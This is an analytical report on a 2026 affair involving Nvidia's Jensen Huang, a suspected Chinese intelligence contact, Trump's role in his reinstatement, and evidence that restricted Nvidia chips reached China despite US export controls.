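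The remote-access rule shows that the administration thinks the truce allows it to impose new controls. The rule also gives the two governments something else to bargain over. BIS could soften it as part of a wider deal, though nobody in the administration has publicly offered to do so. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, nine days after the truce expires.

### China's response to the new rule

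On November 17, before Trump arrived, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction" with the rule, Ganglani reports. The US Commerce Department had defended it a day earlier as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Beijing rejects those restrictions, so it was unlikely to accept a measure that makes them more effective.

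Xi held a cordial meeting with Trump two days after the ministry's complaint, on the day the rule took effect, and the Chinese government's readout did not mention the rule. Beijing probably preferred to have a ministry protest while Xi protected the relationship. The airport welcome fits this explanation, as does the timing, because China wanted a successful summit as host and still had a truce to negotiate.

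### What Trump discussed with Xi

Trump's statements on television are on record, but he is the only source for most of what he and Xi said privately about AI and Huang. The table compares his statements with the Chinese readout of the November 19 meeting.

| Subject | What Trump said in public | What China's readout says |
|---|---|---|
| AI | He and Xi discussed it at dinner | Xi called for cooperation on safety and human control |
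| Huang | Came up "briefly" (November 18); discussed "at length" (November 23) | Nothing |
| Blackwell sales | He would allow them in two or three years | Nothing |
| Trade | The Board of Trade had made trade more balanced; China should buy more farm goods | Xi called for more communication and mutual benefit |

The readout supports Trump's statement that AI was a subject of the visit, although it covers the formal meeting and he was talking about the dinner. It also suggests that the two leaders may have discussed AI safety more than chip supply. Trump presented the Blackwell timetable to Ingraham as his own intention, and nothing in the readout indicates that he offered it to Xi. That distinction may not have mattered much to Chinese officials, because he made the remark publicly, in their country, on the morning of his meeting with Xi.

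Trump's two accounts of the conversation about Huang are harder to reconcile. On CNBC he told Javers, "I spoke with the president at length about Jensen", and said that Xi called Huang brilliant but did not really know him. Both accounts could be accurate if the longer conversation took place after the Fox interview. It would more likely have happened elsewhere during the summit than in the formal meeting, which lasted only an hour, because the two men had much else to discuss there. Trump may also have exaggerated on November 23, when he was defending Huang's return and had a reason to stress how highly others rated him.

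If the later account is right, Trump discussed Huang at length with Xi while the FBI was still looking into the affair. US officials suspected Chinese intelligence of targeting Huang, but Trump did not say in either account whether he raised that suspicion with Xi.

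## What Trump knew about Huang, and Trump's support for Huang's return

For more than a week before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, reporters had been asking him when he first heard the suspicion about Alice Huang. Unnamed officials claim he received at least two warnings, the first in late 2025. Trump has said he learned of the matter only recently, that somebody may have mentioned it earlier, and that he had not heard she was a spy. He defended Jensen Huang throughout, and claimed credit when Nvidia's board reinstated him on November 23.

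### The reported warnings

Most of the reports come from The New York Times. On November 8, the newspaper reported that in the spring Rubio had overseen a highly classified memo warning senior officials that Huang was close to a Chinese spy (Political Wire, *Rubio Flagged Nvidia CEO's Ties to Chinese Spy*, 2026). Within two days, it had also reported that officials had briefed Trump himself about a year earlier and that nobody had acted on the information (Mesa, *Trump briefed on Jensen Huang spy claim as Nvidia's $25M gift scrutinized*, 2026).

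The intelligence reportedly came from surveillance of Alice Huang. Agencies had monitored her communications for at least a year, and Jensen Huang appeared in the intercepts. US agencies normally hide the names of Americans in such material, but officials identified him by requesting his name, a step called unmasking. The memo also drew on the smuggling investigation into Megaspeed, according to Curi and Caputo.

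The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump called Jensen Huang to keep him at Nvidia*, which relays a later New York Times article, dates the two warnings to late 2025 and the spring of 2026. The second probably came from Rubio, who reportedly warned Trump in person in May aboard Air Force One, on the way to Beijing, before Huang boarded at a refueling stop in Anchorage, Alaska. Huang had not been on the original list of executives for the trip, and Trump invited him after journalists noticed his absence. The newspaper could not establish whether officials had left him off because of the memo.

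If this account is right, Trump took Huang to China within hours of hearing that a suspected Chinese agent was close to him. Raw Story's *Trump's claim he was never warned about Nvidia spy suspect unravels* (2026) reports that on November 22 the newspaper's sources added that Trump had dismissed the warnings and said he did not want to get involved, even when Rubio pressed him. Raw Story's *'The president knew'* (2026) reports that the news site Zeteo had already said, also citing unnamed sources, that "the president knew".

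### How strong the reports are

The memo is the best-supported part of the story. The New York Times and Axios each reported it from their own sources, and the Commerce Department did not comment when Axios wrote that Lutnick had received a copy. Fewer accounts support the claim that somebody told Trump, and the sources for The New York Times and Zeteo may be the same people. They may also have had a motive for telling the story, since it makes Rubio look vigilant and Trump careless.

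The warnings may have been firmer than the intelligence behind them. *CNN's Bertrand Reports U.S. Intel Agencies 'Still Working' to Verify Huang Mistress* (Boniello, 2026) says CNN reported on November 12 that agencies were still working to verify that Alice Huang was a spy. Hindustan Times' *Marco Rubio's memo presented CIA report on Jensen Huang in stronger terms* (2026) relayed a claim that the memo had overstated the CIA's findings. The New York Times, however, described an assessment that Chinese intelligence had recruited Alice Huang. Agencies can make such an assessment while still trying to confirm it, because an assessment is a judgement from incomplete evidence.

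Trump could therefore have had a reason to wait. Peter Mattis, a former CIA counterintelligence analyst who runs the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, told Mesa that knowing something is different from having something "really actionable". A president who acted on every tip about an executive would do a lot of harm. That is a reason to leave Huang alone, but not to take him to Beijing, as Trump did. Doubts about whether she was a spy also have no bearing on whether Trump had heard the suspicion.

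### Trump's answers

Trump's answers changed over two weeks. Mesa's article reports his answers of November 8 and 9, and *Trump 'would not mind' Jensen Huang reinstated as Nvidia CEO* (Goodinn, 2026) reports those of November 16. He gave the November 18 answer in his Fox News interview. On November 23 he spoke to several news organisations, as described in Raw Story's *'Who isn't in contact?' Trump astonishes with shrug at China spy report* (2026) and *Trump clams up on what he knew about Nvidia spy scandal* (2026), and in NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026).

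| Date | Subject | Trump's answer |
|---|---|---|
| November 8 | Whether he wished he had acted sooner on the intelligence | "I don't think so" |
| November 9 | When he first heard of the matter | "Not too long ago" |
| November 9 | Whether he knew during the May trip | "No, I didn't hear about it then" |
| November 9 | Whether he had seen a memo | "It could have been mentioned" |
| November 16 | Whether Alice Huang was a spy | "Nobody's proven that" |
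| November 16 | National security concerns about the relationship | "I haven't heard" |
| November 18 | Whether she was a spy | He had not heard that she was |
| November 23 | Her reported contacts with China's spy agency | "Well, who isn't in contact?" |
| November 23 | Whether he had received a briefing | "You'll have to figure that out" |
| November 23 | Whether the warning had worried him | "I won't get into it" |

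Some of these statements are consistent with each other. On November 9 Trump also said that the FBI was looking into the matter "in terms of something else", which he did not explain, and that Huang had denied knowing the woman was a spy. Both can be true, because the FBI investigates the targets of foreign intelligence as well as its agents. Nobody has proven the allegation, and prosecutors have not charged Alice Huang with anything.

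Trump's statements on November 16 and 18 that he had not heard of a concern are much harder to accept, because he had asked Huang about the allegation by November 9. They can be true only if he meant that nobody had shown him proof.

His answer about the May trip contradicts the report that Rubio warned him on the plane. Either the newspaper's sources are wrong or Trump is, perhaps because he forgot. He allowed for that by adding that the memo, if somebody mentioned it, "didn't make much of an impact on me". It is possible, though he would have had to forget a warning from his own national security adviser about a man who was about to board his plane. His answer of November 8 fits the reports better than his later ones, because he did not dispute the question's premise that he had received the intelligence. That is weak evidence, since presidents often answer reporters' questions without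 correcting their premises.

When Newsweek asked the White House to expand on Trump's remarks, the press office referred the magazine back to them. The denial that he knew in May therefore comes from Trump himself, and by November 23 he was declining to repeat it.

### Why the timing matters

Democrats in Congress connected the warnings to chip policy. On November 10 Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, complained on the Senate floor that Trump had responded to them by inviting Huang to Beijing, taking his advice on chips and accepting $25 million from Nvidia for a new White House ballroom. Schumer called for an investigation into Nvidia's influence on national security decisions. Senior Democrats on the House Foreign Affairs Committee also demanded that Lutnick explain his department's chip approvals.

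Schumer's criticism depends on the order of events, which is only partly known. Nvidia became a contributor to the ballroom in October 2025, and Trump announced the H200 sales on December 8. A warning in "late 2025" could have come before, between or after these events. If it came before December 8, Trump let China buy a better chip after learning of the suspicion about a woman close to the policy's main advocate. If it came later, the suspicion could not have affected his decision. Mesa points out that the reporting does not establish whether the briefing came before the donation, or whether the donation influenced any decision.

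The timing of the licences is also mixed evidence. Reuters reported on May 14, during the Beijing trip and shortly after Rubio's memo had circulated, that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s. But Nvidia had disclosed its first H200 licence in February, so the memo could not have influenced the early approvals, though the department could have reconsidered them.

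Mattis thought the most important issue was whether Chinese intelligence had shaped American policy. He argued that spies who target a company's top executives want political influence more than technical secrets, because presidents listen to those executives. Even in the worst case, he did not believe that Huang had knowingly worked for China, but he thought there had probably been "a substantial effort to shape his understanding". Huang also had commercial reasons to want access to the Chinese market, regardless of whom he was seeing.

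### Kennedy's comments

John Kennedy's comments carried some weight because he is a Republican and his committee oversees export controls. On November 12, the day Huang resigned, Kennedy told CNN's *The Arena* that there was "a lot of truth" to the reports, but he was unsure whether Trump had known.

Kennedy's remark does not confirm that anybody warned Trump, and he was probably making an inference. If he had seen a record of Trump's briefing, he would have had no reason to be uncertain about it. "A lot of truth" could also refer to other parts of the story, such as Rubio's memo or the affair, which Huang had already admitted.

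Kennedy soon turned his attention to the Commerce Department. Mollman's *John Kennedy Jokes Bessent, Lutnick Could 'Stab Each Other'* describes a November 22 NBC interview in which he agreed that the Nvidia crisis had put national security at risk. He said he was less interested in hearing from Huang than from Lutnick and Bessent, whom he wanted to question together under oath, and joked that he would ask them "not to stab each other".

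Kennedy then said it appeared that the department had let the Chinese Communist Party get around the chip controls, unless its officials were incompetent. He did not think they were, so he concluded that they "knowingly allowed this to happen". He stressed the word "appears" and offered no specific evidence.

Kennedy argues by elimination but leaves out at least one possibility. Officials could have known that Megaspeed was under suspicion and delayed blacklisting it to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, without knowing that any particular chips were on their way to China. That decision would be questionable, but it is different from knowingly permitting smuggling. Kennedy also did not say which chips he meant. If he meant chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, renting them was generally legal until November 19. If he meant licensed H200s, the department had openly approved the sales under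 a policy Trump had announced.

Kennedy kept up the criticism after his committee questioned Huang in public on December 3. Three days later he told CNN's Jake Tapper that Lutnick's department was to blame and proposed taking away one of Lutnick's main responsibilities, according to Raw Story's *MAGA senator knifes Howard Lutnick with 'Titanic' jab* (2026). *'More Zeal Than Wisdom'* (Camp, 2026) takes its title from the senator's criticism. The phrase suggests poor judgement, a milder charge than Kennedy had made on NBC.

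He will get part of what he asked for when Lutnick testifies to the committee on December 17, a week later than CBS News' *Lutnick agrees to testify as Bessent blames him* reported. Kennedy could use the hearing to ask whether Lutnick discussed Rubio's memo with Trump. So far Kennedy has aimed most of his public criticism at Lutnick, who is an easier target for a Republican than the president.

### Trump's campaign for Huang

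Trump tried to save Huang's job even before Huang resigned. On November 10, two days before the resignation, he phoned Huang and urged him to keep fighting, according to two people briefed on the call, whom The New York Times quoted and The Jerusalem Post cites.

On November 16 Trump told reporters that Huang had "learned a big lesson" and that he "would not mind" seeing him back. The next day the board's chair said the board did not intend to reinstate Huang. On November 22, hours after The New York Times published its report on Alice Huang's contacts with Chinese intelligence, Trump went further and wrote on his social network that he hoped the board would rehire Huang. The directors reportedly met late that night and announced their decision the next morning.

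Trump told CNBC, "I made the deal," according to ABC News (*'I made the deal'*, 2026). He said he had spoken to board members "directly and indirectly". Semafor reported that he had phoned into the meeting. Trump neither confirmed nor denied this, but said he was "represented" there. His communications director, Steven Cheung, told Gioino (*'Totally involved'*, 2026) that the president was "totally involved" and that "we have to protect our geniuses".

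Trump and the board gave different reasons for the reversal. The board cited the government's input on security and several meetings with Huang that had convinced it of his "candor and ability to lead". Trump thought the fall in Nvidia's share price had made the directors "a lot easier" to convince than they would have been a week and a half earlier. Both explanations could be true. The shares rose by more than 30 per cent on the day of the announcement, so investors clearly wanted Huang back.

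### The assurance on national security

Trump told CNBC about the government input that had convinced the board that Huang's return posed no security risk. The directors "did ask for assurance", he said, "and we gave them assurances at least with everything we know". The board was relying, at least in part, on a president who wanted Huang to return and had said a week earlier that he had not heard of any security concerns.

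Rubio, who had reportedly raised those concerns, played no part in Trump's private effort to reinstate Huang and was "particularly angry" when he learned of it, according to a CBS News report cited in Raw Story's *Rubio 'particularly angry' after being cut out of Trump's secret maneuver* (2026). Other officials with access to the intelligence may have advised the board, but neither Nvidia nor the White House has identified any.

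The administration made three claims of varying strength about Huang that day. The narrowest, which Trump attributed to Attorney General Todd Blanche, was that the government "does not possess evidence that he has engaged in any unlawful conduct". *Trump Applauds NVIDIA's Decision to Reinstate Jensen Huang* (Lee, 2026) quotes Trump's own statement that the government had "no reason to believe" Huang's return posed any security risk. Trump also told CNBC that a "very thorough investigation" had "exonerated" Huang.

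Blanche's statement doesn't support the other two, because a lack of evidence while inquiries are still open is not an exoneration. An executive can also be a security risk without breaking any law, for example if a foreign agency has learned enough about his private life to pressure him. ABC News asked the White House which investigation Trump meant. The board's investigation was still under way, and Trump had told reporters two weeks earlier that the FBI was looking into the matter.

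Trump also argued that the real danger was losing Huang. He told CNBC that China might offer Huang the leadership of Huawei, its largest technology company, and that Huang might accept "if he was treated badly". Trump gave no sign that Huang had considered this. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the assurance to the board, since a chief executive who might take his knowledge to Huawei out of anger would be a considerable security risk.

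### The conflict with enforcement

Critics see a conflict because Trump oversees the investigating departments. The Justice Department is pursuing a criminal case against Megaspeed, which may lead it to examine Nvidia's sales, and BIS polices Nvidia's exports. An investigator who found something damaging about Huang would now be contradicting the president. The day before the board reinstated Huang with the president's assurance, Bessent was still waiting for answers from Nvidia's interim leaders, directors and lawyers.

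Trump also had money at stake. At the end of 2025, Nvidia was one of his three largest individual shareholdings, worth between $12.5 million and $58 million, and Gioino reports that he bought up to $380,000 more a few weeks before the scandal. When CNBC asked whether the fall in the shares had influenced his efforts, Trump replied, "Probably so, but the bigger impact was the long term."

The White House says outside advisers manage Trump's investments without his direction. The disclosures contain no evidence that he ordered the purchases or that the advisers saw classified intelligence. That is a reasonable reply to a suspicion of insider trading, but the conflict of interest remains because Trump can know he owns the shares without choosing when to buy them. Richard Painter, the chief White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, told Newsweek that one concern was that Trump or his appointees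 might pursue policies that raise the value of his stocks. Federal conflict-of-interest rules do not formally bind a president, though the government's ethics office has long advised presidents to act as if they did.

Trump's defenders can point out that his support for Huang did not visibly loosen any export control. BIS blacklisted Megaspeed on the day Huang returned, and Trump said the same day that Huang could not sell Blackwell chips to China. The rule on remote access remained in force. Hassett defended the administration's handling of the affair on television six days after Huang's return. Doubt remains about the investigations that are still open, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials have found nothing or have stopped looking.

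Trump sounded slightly more guarded after Huang's closed-door testimony began. When asked on December 1 about Huang's claim that he did not know Alice Huang was a spy, Trump called it "a big statement" (Christoph, 2026, *Trump on Jensen Huang's 'I Didn't Know She Was a Spy' Defense*). Three weeks earlier, Trump had repeated Huang's denial to reporters and added, "I really believe him."

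## Evidence on whether restricted chips reached China

Hassett pledged tighter controls if restricted chips had reached the wrong hands, but he did not confirm that they had. Public evidence suggests that some reached China. Chinese loan documents place a rack of 72 Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre, a Texas company has pleaded guilty to smuggling Nvidia chips, and Huang told the Senate on December 3 that he now believed smuggling was happening. There is much weaker evidence that Megaspeed sent chips to China, or that Nvidia or American officials knew of particular shipments. Chinese companies also remotely used restricted chips located in South-east Asia, which was generally legal until November 19.

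### The Blackwell rack in Shanghai

The best evidence that restricted chips reached China comes from a loan. Shanghai Shuoyao borrowed 96 million yuan (about $14 million) from Shanghai Innovation Bank and offered computing equipment as collateral. Documents submitted to Chinese regulators in November 2026 gave the serial number of a GB300 NVL72, according to a Bloomberg investigation carried in The Business Times, *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). A GB300 NVL72 is a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips, an improved version of Blackwell. The documents placed it at the Yangtze River Delta Project, a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang.

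Bloomberg traced the serial number to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company that assembles Nvidia chips into servers. On November 30 Gigabyte confirmed it had shipped the equipment to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). Gigabyte could not explain how the rack had reached Shanghai and said it should never have gone there. It did not name the customer.

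The rack was a demonstration unit that Gigabyte says it shipped under an export licence, according to Radar Digital's *Gigabyte traces Blackwell chips from China to Malaysia* (2026). EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026) also mentions the licence. The licence may have been Taiwanese, because the United States did not yet require one for most Malaysian buyers. A licence to ship the rack to Malaysia would not have allowed anyone to send it on to China.

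This evidence is strong because a Chinese borrower's paperwork matches a Taiwanese manufacturer's shipping records. However, no independent inspector is known to have seen the rack in Shanghai. A dishonest borrower could have pledged a rack it did not have, but it would have needed a real rack's serial number. The loan was also oddly large for one rack. At $30,000 each, the 72 chips would cost about $2.2 million, so the bank probably had other security or valued the rack far above its normal price. If the rack is in Shanghai, somebody almost certainly diverted it, because the US government does not let Nvidia sell these chips in China.

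A second borrower, Shanghai Kezhan, described a GB200 server at the same data centre when it obtained a 90 million yuan loan in late 2025. The GB200 also uses Blackwell chips. Its description is weaker evidence than a serial number that the manufacturer has confirmed.

Neither loan is evidence that Megaspeed moved the equipment. Shuoyao called its ties to Megaspeed "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation" (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*). Gigabyte declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer. Reuters reviewed shipping records showing that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026 from suppliers that included a Gigabyte unit, but the rack went to Malaysia.

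### Other servers in Chinese financing records

Reuters found a larger but more ambiguous set of records in a credit registry run by China's central bank. Companies linked to Alice Huang had used up to 764 AI servers and modules, worth $270 million, to raise money, according to The Korea Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026). Many were at the same Shanghai data centre. The records do not show whether the servers contained banned chips or when they entered China.

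One entry lists 128 servers with eight processors each, or 1,024 chips, and a combined speed of 989 petaflops (989,000 trillion operations a second). That is about 966 trillion operations a second per chip. The H100 and H200 each perform about 989 trillion a second on 16-bit numbers, so the chips were probably from the same Hopper generation. They were much too fast to be H20s, the weaker chips that Nvidia later designed for China.

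The 128 servers could still have been imported legally. The H800, an earlier version for the Chinese market, has the same speed, and Nvidia could sell it in China until the autumn of 2023.

China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026) identifies the main lessee as Century Litong, a server rental company and one of Nvidia's preferred cloud partners. An arm of AVIC, a state-backed aviation and defence group, financed 128 servers and leased them to Century Litong. AVIC's involvement does not by itself show military use, because a leasing company can own equipment without running anything on it. Some of the declared values may also refer to the same purchases, so $270 million is a poor guide to how much equipment entered China.

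### Megaspeed's purchases and the missing chips

Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a partner within four days of the company's creation in 2023, and Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in South-east Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Megaspeed reportedly bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia hardware. At $30,000 per chip, $4 billion would buy about 133,000 chips, though some of the money must have gone on servers and networking.

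Showing that chips are missing requires comparing the number Megaspeed received with the number in its data centres. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, wanted to know whether Nvidia could account for chips that had apparently gone missing, according to EconoTimes' *Hassett Says Nvidia Safeguards Should Tighten If Chips Reached Wrong Hands* (2026). BIS agents and Singaporean officers checked a Megaspeed site in June 2025, but the joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments does not give the number of chips they found, so the size of any gap can only be guessed.

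Megaspeed says it cooperated with American inspectors, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Huang told the Senate that Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025 after Megaspeed resisted Nvidia's attempts to inspect equipment, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). Both accounts could be true if Megaspeed let in government inspectors but not Nvidia. A data centre may have ordinary reasons to keep a supplier out, such as its tenants' privacy, but a company suspected of diverting chips had a good reason to let Nvidia in.

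In December 2025, Megaspeed, which was under investigation, said there was "no evidence" of illicit exports to China. Neither BIS nor the Justice Department had reached that conclusion. Megaspeed commissioned its "comprehensive census" of chips eleven months later, which suggests that it did not have a complete, independently checked count when it issued the denial.

Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia stopped selling to it, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Server makers and resellers could legally keep supplying Megaspeed until BIS put it on the Entity List, so the delay in listing it probably mattered more than Nvidia's early cut-off would suggest. The imports are not evidence of smuggling, because it was legal to bring the chips into South-east Asia.

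### Smuggling cases

Criminal cases give better evidence about smuggling in general because prosecutors can obtain invoices, messages and seized goods. Smugglers typically use false paperwork to send restricted chips on to China.

| Case | Alleged or admitted quantity | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, November 2025 | 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, exported to China; agents stopped later shipments | Four people charged |
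| Texas, December 2025 | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s exported or nearly exported | A businessman and his company pleaded guilty |
| New York, March 2026 | $2.5 billion of servers sold to a South-east Asian company; at least $510 million of them diverted to China within a few weeks in 2025 | Three people charged, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro |
| Chinese national, reported in November 2026 | 917 servers | Charged |

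The Texas case is the most useful for judging whether smuggling happened, because the defendants admitted it. The Justice Department announced it on December 8, 2025, the day Trump said he would allow licensed sales of the H200, so whether exporting the same chip was legal could depend on whether the seller had a licence.

The New York charges involve far larger quantities, but they are allegations. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports the charges over the 917 servers, which would hold about 7,300 chips if each had eight. Malaysia and Singapore are expanding their own investigations.

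### Estimates of the total

Prosecutions cover only the smuggling that is caught, so researchers have tried to estimate the total. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024. Their median estimate was 140,000. The range is wide because they worked from public evidence, such as press reports of individual deals, and had to guess how much it missed.

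In July 2025, the Financial Times concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At $30,000 each, that would be about 33,000 chips, or 133,000 a year. Black-market buyers probably paid more per chip, which would lower the number. Even so, the result is close to the median for 2024.

If these estimates are roughly right, smugglers brought more advanced chips into mainland China in one year than licensed sellers were known to have delivered there by November 2026. But neither estimate covers 2026, and smuggling may have changed since the administration began approving H200 sales.

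### Remote use from abroad

Chinese companies could use restricted chips without smuggling them into China. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The Business Times reported that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi AI models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. This suggests that Moonshot relies heavily on chips abroad.

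Remote use is easier to establish than smuggling because the companies involved generally had no legal reason to hide it. BIS treated remote use as a fact when it wrote its November rule. The amount is less certain because data centres do not publish who their tenants are or how many chips each one uses.

Renting chips was generally legal before November 19 because BIS did not treat cloud computing as an export. A Malaysian company could rent 1,000 Blackwell chips to a developer in Beijing, but it needed a licence to ship them there.

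There were exceptions. A supplier that sold chips to a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia already needed a licence, and lying about the final user could make the original export illegal. Some rentals also broke private contracts. Gigabyte says it told customers not to rent computing power to Chinese-backed companies. A customer that did so could lose its supplier without having committed a crime.

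Politicians often do not distinguish between the two practices. Scott said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Customs checks at the Chinese border would not affect chips that remain in Johor.

### Huang's testimony on diversion

Huang's closed interview with House members on December 1 added little about where the chips went. According to the Republican majority's summary, he did not know or recall why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. Two days later, he told senators that Nvidia had stopped because Megaspeed resisted inspections. The accounts may differ because his staff briefed him in between or because the summary simplified his answers.

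At the Senate hearing, Huang told Scott, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*), but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls. He had not previously acknowledged that advanced Nvidia chips had been smuggled to China, according to MPR News' *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In May 2025 he had told reporters in Taipei that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He had also argued that Nvidia's largest systems were too big to smuggle.

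Huang's admission is credible because it was against Nvidia's interest, but it is little evidence of how much smuggling occurred. He stated it as a belief, and the Texas guilty plea and the Shanghai rack had already made a flat denial difficult. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). He also testified that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China and was still investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

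### What Nvidia and officials knew

Nvidia had reason to suspect Megaspeed by June 2025, when it put the company on its "no sell" list. Suspecting a customer of sending chips to China is different from knowing it, and Huang denies that Nvidia knowingly diverted anything. But "knowledge" under the export regulations also includes deliberately avoiding the facts, so investigators will want to know what warnings Nvidia's staff received before June, while Nvidia was still selling to Megaspeed, and whether they later knew that other suppliers had taken over.

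Nvidia approved Megaspeed in four days, which suggests a superficial check but doesn't prove that anyone at Nvidia knew what the chips were for. Senator Elizabeth Warren went further at the hearing and accused Huang of having "repeatedly lied to the American people". Huang's May 2025 statement looks bad beside what he said in December, but it was a lie only if he knew at the time that it was false.

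The joint statement by the Justice and Commerce departments did not allege wrongdoing by Nvidia or by Commerce officials, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Trump also cited Attorney General Todd Blanche as saying the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. Both statements count in Nvidia's favour, because the Justice Department is leading the criminal investigation of Megaspeed and can see evidence that outsiders cannot. But the investigation is unfinished, and the lack of an accusation does not clear the company. The department also answers to a president who campaigned for Huang's return.

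Commerce suspected diversion when it opened its investigation in 2024, so officials knew of the risk well before they blacklisted Megaspeed. No public evidence shows that they knowingly allowed a particular illegal shipment, which is roughly what Kennedy accused them of. The joint statement is weak evidence in their favour because Commerce was one of the two departments that issued it. EconoTimes reports that senior House Democrats asked Lutnick to provide the underlying records by December 1, including any on whether Nvidia contacted investigators.

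### What would count as confirmation

An independent inspection that matched the Shanghai rack's serial number to Gigabyte's records would be the simplest confirmation, but Beijing is unlikely to let American officials carry one out. The next best evidence is in Malaysia. If Gigabyte or the Malaysian authorities identified the customer, investigators could find out whether the customer still had the rack, who bought it if not, and which documents accompanied it.

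To account for its chips, Megaspeed's census would have to list each one by serial number and location, not just give a total, and somebody would have to compare that list with the sales records of Nvidia, the server makers and the resellers. An American law firm is leading the count, but Megaspeed is paying for it, so a check by BIS or Singapore would be more credible. If chips that Megaspeed received were missing, that would be strong evidence of diversion, though investigators would still need to show that the chips went to China.

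Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which could make such searches easier by requiring advanced chips to have a way to verify their location. In one method, a chip replies to signals from computers at known places. Because no signal can travel faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance. If a chip that was supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur never replied quickly enough to computers nearby, BIS would have a reason to visit.

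Proof that Nvidia or American officials knew restricted chips were reaching China would have to come from their own communications. A message warning that a customer was sending chips to China, followed by another sale to that customer, would damage Nvidia far more than the discovery of more racks in Shanghai.

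## Hassett's pledge to tighten controls

On November 29, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, promised on CNN's *State of the Union* to tighten controls if the most advanced chips had reached the wrong hands. He also promised stricter vetting for sales of the next generation. The council has no power to change export rules. Four days later, Huang told senators that he believed chips were being smuggled.

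### The two commitments

Hassett's first commitment was conditional. *White House downplays security risk of Jensen Huang's affair* (Jalonick, 2026) quotes him on the possibility that a few of "the greatest chips, the latest chips" had got into "bad hands", directly or through data centres. He said this "has to be tightened up if that's true".

Hassett said that action was needed but did not promise that anybody would take it. Bloomberg's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026) made his statement sound firmer, reporting that controls "will be" tightened if somebody confirms that the chips are in Chinese hands.

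Hassett's condition also covered indirect access through data centres. BIS had already treated such access as a fact when it wrote its November rule on remote access, so that part of the condition was arguably met before he stated it. He may have been describing a problem that the administration thought it had just fixed, in which case the pledge adds something only for chips that physically reached China. He blurred the condition further by saying that "we have recognized that there is something that could have been done better".

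The second commitment was probably unconditional. Bloomberg reports that procedures "would also be more rigorous" for sales of the next generation, and mentions no condition. A reporter might use "would" either for a conditional promise or to paraphrase a plain "will". But the government doesn't need proof of past diversion to vet future products more carefully.

It is less clear which sales he meant. Nvidia is not allowed to sell Blackwell chips or their successors to China, so he was probably thinking of buyers in other countries who might pass the chips on. Since November 19, the remote-access rule has required a licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, unless the buyer is American-owned. Stricter vetting could mean reviewing those licence applications more closely or requiring licences for more countries. He might also have been thinking of the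 Blackwell sales to China that Trump had suggested for two or three years' time, in which case stricter vetting would accompany a loosening of the controls.

### Hassett's defence of the administration

CNN's Jake Tapper asked Hassett how supporting Huang fit with the goal of keeping advanced technology from China. Hassett replied, "I'm sorry that you're confused about this" (Williams, 2026, *Tapper Presses Hassett Over Trump's Nvidia CEO Support*). He said the policy was to let American companies sell older chips abroad while restricting the newest ones. He also denied that Lutnick had deliberately delayed action against Megaspeed, which put him at odds with Bessent.

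Hassett played down the possible damage. He argued that even if some previous-generation chips ended up in the wrong hands, the technology was moving so fast that China would only briefly narrow a large American lead. This is a fair point about old chips, but the rack that is in Shanghai, according to Chinese loan documents, contains Blackwell Ultra chips, which are far from obsolete. His argument also weakens the case for his pledge, since there is less reason to tighten controls if leaks do little harm.

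On CBS the same day, Hassett defended Trump's part in Huang's return. He said the government should not choose chief executives, but "you also don't want people getting fired because they have the wrong facts". Huang had admitted an affair, so the disputed facts presumably concerned espionage or the risk to security. Hassett told CNN that the administration had informed the board's decision and that Nvidia had the final say. Trump had said more bluntly that the board did "what we wanted them to do".

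### Who would confirm it?

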